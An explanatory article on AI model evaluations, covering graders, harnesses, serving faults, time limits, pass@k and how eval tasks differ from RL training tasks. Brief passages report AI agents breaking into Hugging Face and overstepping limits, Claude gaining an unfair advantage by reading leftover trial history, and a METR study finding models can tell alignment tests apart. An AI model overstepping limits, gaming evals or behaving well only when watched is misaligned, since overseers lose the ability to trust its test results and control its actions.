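# AI model evaluations: what an eval is, who builds it, and how it shapes model development

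## What is an eval, and where does it fit in the making of a model?

An eval, short for evaluation, is a set of tasks and a way of grading the answers, used to measure what an AI model does. The smallest possible eval has one task. For example, the prompt could be: "A train leaves at 14:50 and the journey takes 35 minutes. When does it arrive? Answer in the form HH:MM." The grading rule gives one point for the correct answer, 15:25, and none for anything else. A program sends the prompt to the model, collects the reply and applies the rule. An eval with 500 such questions works the same way, and its score is usually the share the model gets right.

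*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an eval this way: "give an AI an input, then apply grading logic to its output". Most of the difficulty is in choosing the input and the grading logic. If the grading logic accepts only one wording, a model that correctly answers "twenty-five past three" to a question about a train time can score zero. The task can also be much larger than a sum. A model might have several hours to fix a fault in a software project, and be graded on whether the repaired program passes a set of tests.

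"Evaluation" can also mean user surveys, live experiments on customers or long interviews with experts. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written by a group of government AI institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses the narrower term "automated evaluations" for those in which software grades the responses, often using another language model. Most of what developers call evals are automated, since developers can rerun them on every new version of a model. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

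People tend to conclude more from an eval score than it supports. Open Evals, a team at the model-sharing company Hugging Face, advises in its guidebook against saying that a model is the best at some complex ability. Testers can defensibly say only that the model did best on these samples of this task, which they hope are a good proxy for the ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, describes a resulting "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a system turns out to be.

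### Benchmarks, private evals and product tests

The table of percentages in a company's model announcement mostly reports scores on public benchmarks. A benchmark is an eval published so that people can compare different developers' models. MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, is among the best known.

Developers also run private evals to choose between versions of their own model. In the lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Nathan Lambert says that laboratories work to raise their scores on about 50 prioritised evals and report a public subset at the end. He says a good internal eval mainly needs low noise, because developers use it to tell which of two training runs came out better. Developers publish little about this work, and much of what outsiders know comes from open projects such as Olmo 3, which Lambert helped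 to build. Olmo 3 is one of the few models whose developers have documented their training and testing in detail. Laboratories with far larger budgets may well do things differently.

A company that builds a product on someone else's model needs an eval of that product. Descript, whose agent edits videos for its users, told Anthropic that it tests whether the agent avoids breaking anything, does what the user asked, and does it well. Scores on these tests would be of little use for ranking models in general. When the scores are low, an app builder usually cannot retrain the model, so it rewrites the instructions, changes the tools or tries another model.

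### How developers make a model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, it picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers inside the function, and training means adjusting them.

Pretraining comes first and supplies most of the model's knowledge. A program goes through an enormous body of text, compares the model's prediction at each point with the token that comes next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The result is a base model, which answers questions badly even though it continues text well. Given only "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with more quiz questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Testers of base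 models therefore use few-shot prompting, which means putting a few solved examples before the real question so that the model continues the pattern.

Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a grader scores its attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score may come from a second model that imitates human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from software that checks the result. A training task can look exactly like a task in an eval, except that its score is used to change the weights.

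Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the harness lets it apply the knowledge. The harness here is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model decides on the next step. This can go on for hours, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it, so an agent is harder to test than a model that answers one question.

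Throughout training, developers save copies of the model's weights. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a complete model that can be loaded and tested. Open Evals recommends running evals on intermediate checkpoints to confirm that the model is still improving and to catch a training run that has gone wrong. The released model is one of many checkpoints, and according to Lambert, developers choose which one to release based on benchmark scores.

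### Why a model needs evals

A programmer decides what an ordinary program should do, writes instructions for it, and tests whether they work, but nobody writes down a language model's abilities in that way. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes AI as "grown more than designed" and says the company's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people running them. Developers also can't safely infer one ability from another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls abilities "jagged", and its examples, from evidence up to late 2025, include systems that answered expert science questions but failed to count the objects in a picture.

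Looking at a few answers does not show much about a model either, because the same model can answer the same prompt differently. The software normally picks each token partly by chance, and small differences add up over a long task. Anthropic notes that each task has its own success rate, perhaps 90% for one and 50% for another. Someone who tries the second task once will be impressed or disappointed, but one attempt is weak evidence of the rate.

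Training does produce one measurement of its own, the loss, and it is reasonable to ask why that isn't enough. Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability *p* that it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do this for all *N* tokens of a text and average:

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ), with *n* = *N*

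A token that the model gave a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it gave 5% adds 3.0, so a lower sum is better. This measure, also called log-perplexity, shows how well the model predicts text and doesn't test it on any task.

In November 2026 OpenAI made the unusual decision to publish this figure for its own models, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). A Chinese news report on the disclosure, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026), gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. This means the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from about 37% to about 40%. In Pachocki's account, that small step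 separates a model that could hold a fluent conversation from one that could reason effectively in written steps, though this difference can't be seen from the numbers alone.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) observes that the loss barely differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and from the shift to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens during those years, which may distort the comparison somewhat. Even so, somebody who watched only the loss would probably have missed most of the progress, partly because letting a model reason in writing can greatly improve its answers without changing the base model's loss.

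Loss is still useful, and it seems a good sign of a base model's general strength. According to Cotra and Denain, it fell about seven times faster after the start of 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, and since then OpenAI's models have also gained their most striking abilities in mathematics and computer security. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks the performance that people perceive, and Pachocki wants developers to adopt it as a shared measure for safety standards. But a developer who wants to know whether the latest version got better at tax law, or worse at following instructions, still has to give it tasks.

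### Capability and behaviour

A capability eval measures whether a model can do something, such as prove a theorem or find a weakness in a computer system. An eval of safety or behaviour measures what the model does when it has a choice, such as whether it refuses to help with a weapon or admits that it couldn't complete a task. A model can do well on one kind of eval and poorly on the other. Pachocki writes about a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents kept to a limit against manipulating people but overstepped other limits. They would have scored well on a test of hacking skill and poorly on a test of staying within bounds.

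Safety is a reason to run capability evals too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Whether a model could give such help is a matter of capability, while safeguards mainly affect its behaviour, including whether it would help a stranger who asked.

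A good score on a behaviour eval is harder to trust than one on a capability eval, because a model may behave well only during a test, while being tested won't enable it to prove a theorem it otherwise couldn't. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a study from the independent evaluator METR, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) had AI agents explore 19 evals of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers and users intend) and 36 of capability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell alignment evals from capability evals, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap.

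Product teams sometimes use "capability eval" in another sense. Anthropic contrasts it with a regression eval, a set of tasks an agent already handles, which the team reruns to catch any drop in performance.

### How the tasks have changed

Lambert argues that the popular benchmarks of any period reflect what developers were then training models to do. Developers tested base models with few-shot multiple-choice questions. The usual MMLU prompt included five solved examples, and one MMLU question asks for American GDP per capita in 1850. Lambert calls such questions closer to internet trivia than to intelligence, though they measured the knowledge from pretraining well. In 2022 and 2023 developers were training chat assistants to answer open-ended questions, which have no single correct answer. They began to use language models as judges, and Chatbot Arena collected the preferences of ordinary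 users. Over the next year or so post-training expanded to more skills, and the usual evals came to include mathematics, code, factual accuracy and safety. Reasoning models then scored so high on these evals that the scores no longer separated one model from another, which is called saturation. From 2024 developers moved to competition mathematics and to questions written by graduate students and professors, as in Humanity's Last Exam. In the newest evals, agents do whole pieces of professional work. The experts who wrote the tasks for one of these, GDPVal, average 14 years of experience in their industries.

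By late 2026, the strongest models operate computers, do research projects and solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. According to 杨, Pachocki expects the next large drop in loss to bring abilities that nobody has a test for yet.

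## What are the parts of an eval, and how do they produce a score?

An eval task needs a prompt, an environment for the model to work in, and at least one grader to decide whether the model succeeded. Suppose a website lets in anyone who enters a valid username and leaves the password blank. Anthropic's guide sketches a task around a similar fault. In a full version, the prompt might be "Users can log in with an empty password. Fix this, and record every blocked attempt in the security log."

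The environment might hold a copy of the website's code, a database with a few invented users, and a command line. It usually runs in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs, so that the model can't damage anything outside. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, each task is a folder with an instruction, a container setup and a test script, according to the research group Epoch AI.

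### From the prompt to the transcript

The agent harness is the software that turns the model into an agent by carrying out its tool calls. For the login task, it could provide tools for reading files, editing files and running commands. The exchange continues until the model stops making tool calls.

The design of a harness also affects how well the model works. In the 2026 talk *LLM benchmarks in the time of agents*, Florian Brand explains that harnesses usually limit how much of a file the model can read at once. Without a limit, one huge file could fill the model's context, all the text it can take in at a time. Many harnesses also shorten the earlier part of a long session to make room, which is called compaction.

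The evaluation harness is separate software that runs the test. It starts the container, passes the prompt to the agent harness, records what happens, calls the graders and adds up the results. One attempt at one task is a trial, and each trial should start from a fresh copy of the environment. In some of its internal evals, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the history of code changes left over from earlier trials.

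An evaluation harness often comes with its own agent harness, so replacing the evaluation harness can change what the eval measures, though in principle it need not. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation harness, Inspect, has its own version of Terminal-Bench 2.0. According to Inspect's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page, this version uses a different agent harness from the original, with different prompts. Two testers can therefore report a score on "Terminal-Bench 2.0" after testing different agents.

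The vocabulary for evals isn't settled. In *smevals*, which describes a small tool for building evals, Simon Willison (2026) says that the vocabulary took more time than any other part of the project. He calls a trial a "run", and the model together with its settings and agent harness a "config".

### The transcript and the outcome

At the end of a trial, the evaluation harness has a transcript, which is the full record of what the model wrote, which tools it used and what those tools returned. It also has the outcome, which is the final state of the container. The transcript can look like a success even when the outcome is a failure. For example, the model may finish with "Empty passwords are now rejected" after editing an old copy of the login code that the website no longer uses, so anyone can still log in with a blank password.

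In an example from Anthropic, an agent tells a customer their flight is booked, but the outcome depends on whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Similarly, WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use websites, checks that the shop's system received an order instead of relying on the confirmation page.

So graders should normally check the outcome, but the transcript has information that the outcome lacks. For example, an agent could repair the login but print every user's personal details to the screen while doing it. The final code would be correct, and only the transcript would show that the details had been exposed.

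An outcome check can also be too narrow. The benchmark τ2-bench failed Claude Opus 4.5 on one flight-booking task, even though the model had found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the task's author had planned for.

### Three kinds of grader

A grader can be code, another model or a person.

For the login task, a code grader would try to log in with an empty password and then with no password field, and check that both attempts are refused. It can also check that the security log recorded them. It should then log in as an ordinary user with the right password, because otherwise a model could pass by locking everyone out. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real faults in open-source software, similarly requires a solution to make the failing tests pass without breaking tests that passed before.

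Code graders are fast and cheap, and they normally give the same output the same score. But they check only what their author thought of, and a strict one can reject a correct answer over its wording, as with the train time. Authors may also want to check the agent's steps, such as whether it used certain tools in a certain order. Anthropic found such checks too rigid because agents often find valid approaches that nobody anticipated, and it recommends grading what the agent produced instead.

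A model grader reads the work and scores it against a rubric. The rubric for the login task might cover whether the new code is easy to follow and whether the model left unrelated code alone. Tests can't easily measure either. A model grader can also accept many wordings of a correct answer, so it suits essays, research reports and conversations. It costs more than grading with code and can give the same work different scores on different occasions. According to Epoch AI, the choice of grading model can also matter a good deal, so a score may change when a tester replaces only the grader. Anthropic advises using a separate model call for each criterion and letting the grader answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

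A human grader for this task would be a security engineer who reads the new code. The engineer might notice the same fault on the password-reset page, which neither the tests nor the rubric covers. Testers check the other graders against expert judgement, but it is slow and expensive, and experts sometimes disagree, for example about whether a research report is thorough. With thousands of trials to grade, most teams have experts grade only a sample and see whether the model grader agrees.

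Coding evals mostly use tests to check correctness and a model with a rubric to grade quality. The guide's example has five graders only to show the range of graders available.

### From several grades to one number

Say a trial passes all the login tests and the log check, and the model grader gives the code 6 out of 10 for quality. There are several ways to turn this into a result.

If every grader must pass and the bar for quality is 7 out of 10, the trial fails because its quality score is 6. With weights of 70% for the tests, 10% for the log and 20% for quality, it scores 0.70 + 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.92, and the tester can keep that number or set a threshold for passing. The weights need care, because a model that leaves the login insecure but writes tidy code and a correct log would still score 0.30. For a security fix, it makes more sense to require that the tests pass and use quality only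 to rank the solutions that pass them.

Partial credit is more useful when a partly completed task has some value. A support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer's identity but can't process the refund has done better than one that fails immediately, but all-or-nothing grading would fail both.

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 has an elaborate system of partial credit, which the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, sets out in full. Agents play unfamiliar games made of coloured squares and have to work out the rules and the goal for themselves. The score for a completed level compares the number of actions the agent took with the number a good human player took:

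level score = (human actions ÷ agent actions)²

ARC-AGI-3 scores each level of a game by dividing the number of actions a human needed by the number the agent needed and squaring the result, with a cap for agents that beat the human. If the human needed 10 actions and the agent needed 100, the agent gets 0.1² = 1% for that level. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. An agent that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. An agent could therefore get 40% on ARC-AGI-3 without finishing any game, whereas on most coding benchmarks 40% would mean that it solved two tasks in five.

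Once each trial has a score, the evaluation harness usually averages the trials of each task and then averages the tasks. If the model fixes the login in three trials out of five, that task scores 60%. *Section 6*, a page of notes on the system card Anthropic published in April 2026 for its model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is an average over 445 trials, five for each of 89 tasks.

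Some evaluation harnesses separate running the trials from grading them. With Willison's tool, a tester who finds a mistake in a grader can regrade the stored runs without paying to run the model again. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now reflect the same separation. Testers must rerun the trials when the first number changes, because the tasks or the environment changed, but they only have to regrade them when the second number changes.

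### Scoring by probability

An older method doesn't ask the model to write anything. Take this multiple-choice question:

Which planet is closest to the sun? (A) Venus (B) Mercury (C) Mars (D) Earth. Answer:

The evaluation harness gives this text to the model and looks up the probability of each letter as the next token. Perhaps A gets 20%, B 35%, C 5% and D 8%, with the rest spread over other tokens. B is the correct answer and has the highest probability of the four, so the model gets the point, even though it would have written something else most of the time.

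lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture* page, which documents a widely used open-source evaluation harness, describes this as the standard treatment of multiple-choice tasks. A variant compares the full answers, "Venus", "Mercury" and so on, by multiplying the probabilities of their tokens (or adding the logarithms, which gives the same ranking). Each extra token multiplies the result by a number below one, so long answers tend to lose, and testers often correct for length.

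The method suits base models, which may have learned a fact but still fail to answer a question about it. Comparing probabilities measures that knowledge without requiring a well-formed answer. It also takes little compute and involves no random sampling. According to Lambert, it remains the standard for evals during pretraining, but since about 2024 developers have mostly graded post-trained models on their written answers.

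This method can't score the login task, which has endless possible solutions and no list of options. It also doesn't let a reasoning model work through the problem before answering. Grading written answers solves both problems, but software then has to find the answer in the text. One math dataset puts the final answer in a box, and another puts it after "The answer is:". An evaluation harness that looks for one format will mark correct answers wrong if the model uses the other. Lambert cites research in which a formatting mismatch cut a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

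### Repeated trials

Scores based on a single trial per task are unsteady. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found that scores on SWE-bench Verified varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Testers therefore repeat each task and must decide how to score a mixture of passes and failures. They can take a simple average or use either of two other measures for more specific questions.

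The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* trials succeeds. To estimate it, a tester runs each task *n* times, where *n* is at least as large as *k*, and counts the number of passes, *c*. Then:

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over all tasks

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose the model attempts the login task 10 times and succeeds 3 times, and the tester wants pass@5. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10 trials, and C(7, 5) = 21 ways to choose 5 of the 7 that failed. So the chance of picking only failures is 21/252, or about 0.08, and pass@5 is about 0.92.

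Lambert points out that a simpler shortcut, taking the model's success rate as 30% and calculating 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, is biased. Suppose a model solves a task exactly half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 75%, and we run it twice. The shortcut gives 0% if both trials fail, 75% if exactly one passes, and 100% if both pass. These outcomes have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, so the shortcut's average estimate is 62.5%, which is too low. The counting formula gives 0%, 100% and 100% in the same three cases, which averages to the correct 75%. The formula comes from a 2021 paper on Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. The paper used 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for *k* up to 100.

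The similar-looking pass^k is the chance that all *k* trials succeed. An agent with a 75% chance on each trial has a 0.75³, or about 42%, chance of succeeding three times in a row. The two measures move apart quickly for the same agent:

| Number of trials (*k*) | At least one succeeds (pass@k) | All succeed (pass^k) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 98% | 42% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 6% |

Which metric matters depends on the product. A programming tool might write ten possible fixes, run the project's tests on each and keep one that works. It needs only one success, so its builders should look at pass@k, provided that the tests can tell a good fix from a bad one. A customer-service agent that issues refunds gets one attempt with each customer and has to get it right every time, so Anthropic recommends pass^k for such products. A programmer who asks once for a login fix and uses what comes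 back mostly cares about pass@1, the average success rate.

These measures can also separate agents with the same average. Suppose one agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, while another has a 50% chance of solving each task. Both average 50%, but with three trials per task, the first agent still scores 50% on both measures, while the second has a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%. The first would be much easier to build a product on, because developers could learn which tasks not to give it.

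Sampling settings also affect these results. A higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random, which can lower pass@1 and raise pass@100 because the attempts vary more.

### How the harness changes the score

Lambert calls a score "a property of the whole system", and one of his examples comes from ARC-AGI-3. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with no harness and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had built by hand, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's report, published in March 2026 and revised in April. The weights were the same both times, so the model evidently could perceive the game and choose good moves when it had the right harness.

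In a less often quoted result from the report, the same model scored 0.0% on another game, both with and without the harness. The researchers had designed their harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest of the public set, where they worked either very well or hardly at all. The game with the 97.1% score wasn't one of the original three, so their harness did carry over to some new games. The foundation concludes that purpose-built harnesses are a poor way to measure general intelligence, because the scores partly reflect the ingenuity of the people who built them. Its official leaderboard uses no harness and gives every model the same short prompt. Opus 4.6 scored 0.5% on this leaderboard at launch.

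A jump from 0% to 97.1% on one game is an extreme case. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the agent harness changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Brand estimated that 15% on that benchmark was equivalent to six to nine months of model progress. The gaps are smaller on the mid-2026 leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI, and 78.2% in Terminus 2, which the benchmark's makers supply. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2.

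Both models did better in their own developer's harness, probably in part because developers now train models inside those harnesses, so the models learn to use their tools. Testing every model in the same harness makes the comparison cleaner, but it may understate what each model can do. Testing each model in its developer's own product gets closer to the best available performance, but testers then can't tell how much of a difference in scores comes from the model. Epoch AI recommends a common harness for comparing models and the leading products for finding out what is possible.

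### How serving software changes the score

A model has to run on a server to answer questions, and the software that runs it can have faults. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's test of the September 2025 version of Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models. The test gave the model more than 1,200 occasions to use a tool. Every tool call the model made on Moonshot's own service was in a valid format, but only 218 valid calls came through on vLLM.

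The engineer found three causes:

- vLLM left out the marker that tells the model it is its turn to reply, so the model often just carried on with the user's text.
- When an earlier message in the conversation was empty, vLLM changed it into a different data format, and a fragment of computer code ended up in the prompt.
- The model sometimes labelled a tool call "search:2" when the official format required a longer name, and vLLM then threw away the whole call.

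A tester unaware of these would have concluded that Kimi K2 was terrible at using tools, even though none of them involved the model's weights.

Lambert's lecture says that the repairs raised tool-call success from below 20% to 99.9%, but in the original report, 99.9% is the share of all 4,000 requests that finished without a crash, including those that involved no tools. The number of valid tool calls rose to 1,007 in the report's final table (971 in its text), and about 24% of the calls the model made were still invalid. Many of these requested tools that weren't available in that conversation. Moonshot's own service prevents such calls with a component that vLLM lacked. Moonshot later released a public test that anyone can use to check whether a company is serving Moonshot's models correctly, and explained in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* that releasing a model's weights is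 only half the job.

Commercial services have had similar trouble. Epoch AI found that when requests for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS went through one intermediary to Amazon's service, they lost their setting for reasoning effort, so low, medium and high all performed the same. Such faults affected newer models more than established ones, which is a problem because people most want independent scores in the weeks after a release.

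### How time limits change the score

Terminal-Bench 2.0 gave each task a wall-clock time limit. If the model reasons at length or the server is busy, the agent can run out of time and fail a task it might have solved with another ten minutes.

Lambert, citing Brand, reports that time limits three to five times longer raised GPT-5.2's score on this benchmark by 6 to 15 points. In his talk, Brand attributes the test to "someone" who had noticed that GPT-5.2 scored lower when set to reason harder. With five times the time, the score rose by about 15 points and this odd result disappeared. It is plausible that the time limit caused it, but the details of the test are hard to check.

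Another page of the same online notes, *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, cites better-documented figures from Anthropic's April 2026 system card. With a four-hour time limit, roughly four times the usual, GPT-5.4's score rose from 68.3% to 75.3%, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 92.1%, ten points above its standard result. Anthropic also used corrected versions of some tasks in these runs, so the extra time doesn't account for the whole gain.

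Memory and processing power have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) compared runs of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the same harness, with only the hardware limits changed. The most generous setting scored 6 points higher than the strictest, partly because fewer containers crashed. The extra memory also let the agent use methods that were impossible under strict limits, such as installing a large set of statistics software where a leaner agent would write the calculations itself. The eval therefore favours agents that use few resources when the limits are strict, and agents that make good use of more resources when the limits are generous.

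People who run leaderboards have to decide what entrants may do. In September 2025 the Terminal-Bench (2025) team replaced an entry that would have taken first place, because the company behind it had changed the time limits, apparently in good faith. The team compared this to giving one student more time in an exam. It has since loosened the limits. In Terminal-Bench 4.0 every task gets eight hours, and the strongest models almost never run out of time.

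Longer limits don't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to decide how many tokens a model may use and how many times it may submit an answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that a fixed compute budget increasingly understates what models can do as they improve. It recommends that testers publish a curve showing the score at each budget, and compare two models only at the same budget.

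## How does an eval differ from training data and from a public benchmark?

The same task can test a model or train it. The login repair, for example, has a prompt, a container and checks for empty passwords. If a developer uses the grader's scores to update the model's weights by reinforcement learning (RL), the task is part of an RL environment. If people only read the scores, it is part of an eval. Stephen Yang, an engineer at Mechanize, which sells RL environments, says in the company's discussion *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code* that RL environments and evals have the same three components and differ largely in how people use them.

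### Two loops

In RL, the model attempts a task several times and an algorithm compares the scores. The Chinese company DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO to train its reasoning models, and its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the formula. Each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage = (score of this attempt − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model attempts the login task 16 times, the group size DeepSeek used, and 4 attempts pass. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each pass has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the passing attempts more likely and the failing ones less likely. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero this way for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which produced about 5.3 million attempts,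 too many for anyone to read.

Researchers run a slower loop around this one, in which they choose the training method, data and settings, train a model, and use evals to see whether their choices helped. For example, DeepSeek's models tended to mix English and Chinese in their reasoning, so its researchers trained a small model with and without a reward for keeping to one language. With the reward, the model kept to one language, did about as well on a mathematics benchmark and did slightly worse on a coding benchmark. DeepSeek kept the reward anyway because it makes the output easier to read. The researchers used the benchmark scores to inform this decision, not to update the model's weights.

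Max Niederman, Mechanize's head of quality, describes customers as perhaps a third tier. A customer chooses among six to ten released models at most, and usually looks only at benchmark scores published by the developers or other organisations. Public benchmarks suit this choice, but developers also run them internally. According to Ege Erdil, Mechanize's chief technology officer, a developer may have hundreds of unreleased checkpoints for every model it releases, and it needs scores for those too. Two neighbouring checkpoints usually differ much less than two companies' products, so a benchmark that easily separates the products may be too noisy to separate the checkpoints. A private eval can also focus on a weakness the developer is currently trying to fix, even if the score would interest nobody else.

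Training and testing also call for somewhat different levels of difficulty. GRPO has no difference to learn from if all 16 attempts at a task pass or all 16 fail. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and RL environment startups for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several wanted the model to pass a training task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested dropping a task from training once the pass rate reached about 70%. An eval task with a 70% pass rate is still useful, since a better checkpoint can score higher and a worse one lower.

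### Demonstrations and preference data

Some training data, such as the demonstrations developers use in supervised fine-tuning, has no environment or grader. A demonstration can't grade other responses by itself, because a login repair that is very different from the demonstrated one may work just as well.

Preference data consists of pairs of responses, with a record of which one is better. DeepSeek collected 66,000 such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores new responses. It had an earlier model judge each pair four times, with the two responses in random order, and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. Preferences are easy to collect in almost any subject. But as Wolfe explains in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, a single preference doesn't show which qualities made one response better, and the reward model may learn to favour something irrelevant, such as length.

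| Type of data | What one item contains | How developers use it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A prompt and a good response | The model learns to imitate the response |
| Preference data | A prompt, two responses and a choice between them | A reward model learns to predict the choice, and its scores then train the main model |
| RL task | A prompt, an environment and a grader | An algorithm uses the scores to update the weights |
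| Eval task | A prompt, an environment and a grader | People use the scores to compare models or checkpoints |

Developers sometimes turn RL tasks into demonstration data by saving a model's successful attempts. A startup founder told Barber and Denain that labs behind the leaders tend to prefer this because large-scale RL is hard to set up.

### Why developers might pay more for an eval task

Mechanize argues that developers should buy fewer tasks for evals than for RL, and pay more for each one. Yang says RL algorithms learn slowly and need very many tasks, while researchers can learn from a few good ones and have little time to waste on bad ones. Erdil adds that developers run each eval task far more often than each RL task, and that it makes little sense to save money on a task and then spend a lot running it. Mechanize would profit if its customers believed this, so its arithmetic is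 worth checking.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated the compute that goes into one RL task:

- One attempt: 500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens = $7.50
- One training run: 64 attempts × $7.50 = $480
- Five uses of the task: 5 × $480 = $2,400

The $15 was the public price of output from xAI's Grok 4 in August 2025. They used it because a developer could sell the same compute to customers at that price. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for a year later, which assumed that attempts of about 100,000 tokens would grow fivefold. The five uses were a guess that they called conservative. They took the 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but that appears to be a mistake, because DeepSeek's paper gives 16 attempts per question for training and 64 for some of its evals. With 16 attempts, the total falls to $600.

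For an eval task, suppose that each attempt also costs $7.50, and that the developer runs the task 30 times on each of 200 checkpoints. That makes 6,000 trials, at a cost of $45,000. The 30 and the 200 are assumptions, chosen to fit Erdil's remarks that developers often run a task "many dozens of times" and have hundreds of checkpoints. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Use of one task | Attempts | Compute at $7.50 per attempt |
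|---|---|---|
| RL, 64 attempts, used 5 times | 320 | $2,400 |
| RL, 16 attempts, used 5 times | 80 | $600 |
| Eval, 30 trials on 200 checkpoints | 6,000 | $45,000 |
| Eval, 5 trials on 20 checkpoints | 100 | $750 |

If each attempt costs the same in both uses, the use with more attempts costs more. On Mechanize's figures, an eval task costs more than an RL task after 320 trials. A developer could reach that number by running 5 trials on each of 64 checkpoints, but not by running 5 on each of only 20.

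The speakers disagreed about these numbers. Niederman first said that the researchers' loop runs much less often, with perhaps hundreds of samples from an eval and many orders of magnitude more from RL. Erdil doubted that evals run less often, since an RL run works on many tasks in parallel and not necessarily on many more in sequence. He added that developers need dozens of trials of each eval task, because a small improvement between checkpoints is otherwise hard to tell from noise. Niederman then settled on saying that RL takes more compute across all tasks together, and Erdil maintained that an eval takes more compute per task. Both claims can be true, since at the costs above, an eval of 300 tasks would use $13.5 million of compute and an RL collection of 50,000 tasks would use $120 million.

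DeepSeek's figures support Erdil on the single task. R1-Zero went through its training questions about 1.6 times, with 16 attempts at each question per pass, or about 26 attempts per question in total. When DeepSeek tested R1 on AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students, it sampled 64 answers to each question, which is more than R1-Zero made per question in all of its training.

The cost of an attempt varies widely. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one academic project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts at agent tasks, or $1.84 each. On PaperBench, where agents try to replicate a research paper, one attempt cost about $400. At that price, 6,000 trials of a single task would cost $2.4 million, so a sensible developer would run far fewer. The $45,000 figure is therefore best read as what a cheap and trusted task might cost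 over its lifetime.

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 talk *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Brendan Foody described an actual RL run that trained an open model on 1,800 professional tasks with about $500,000 of compute. Foody runs Mercor, a company that hires experts to write such tasks. The run used about $280 of compute per task, somewhat less than Mechanize's $480.

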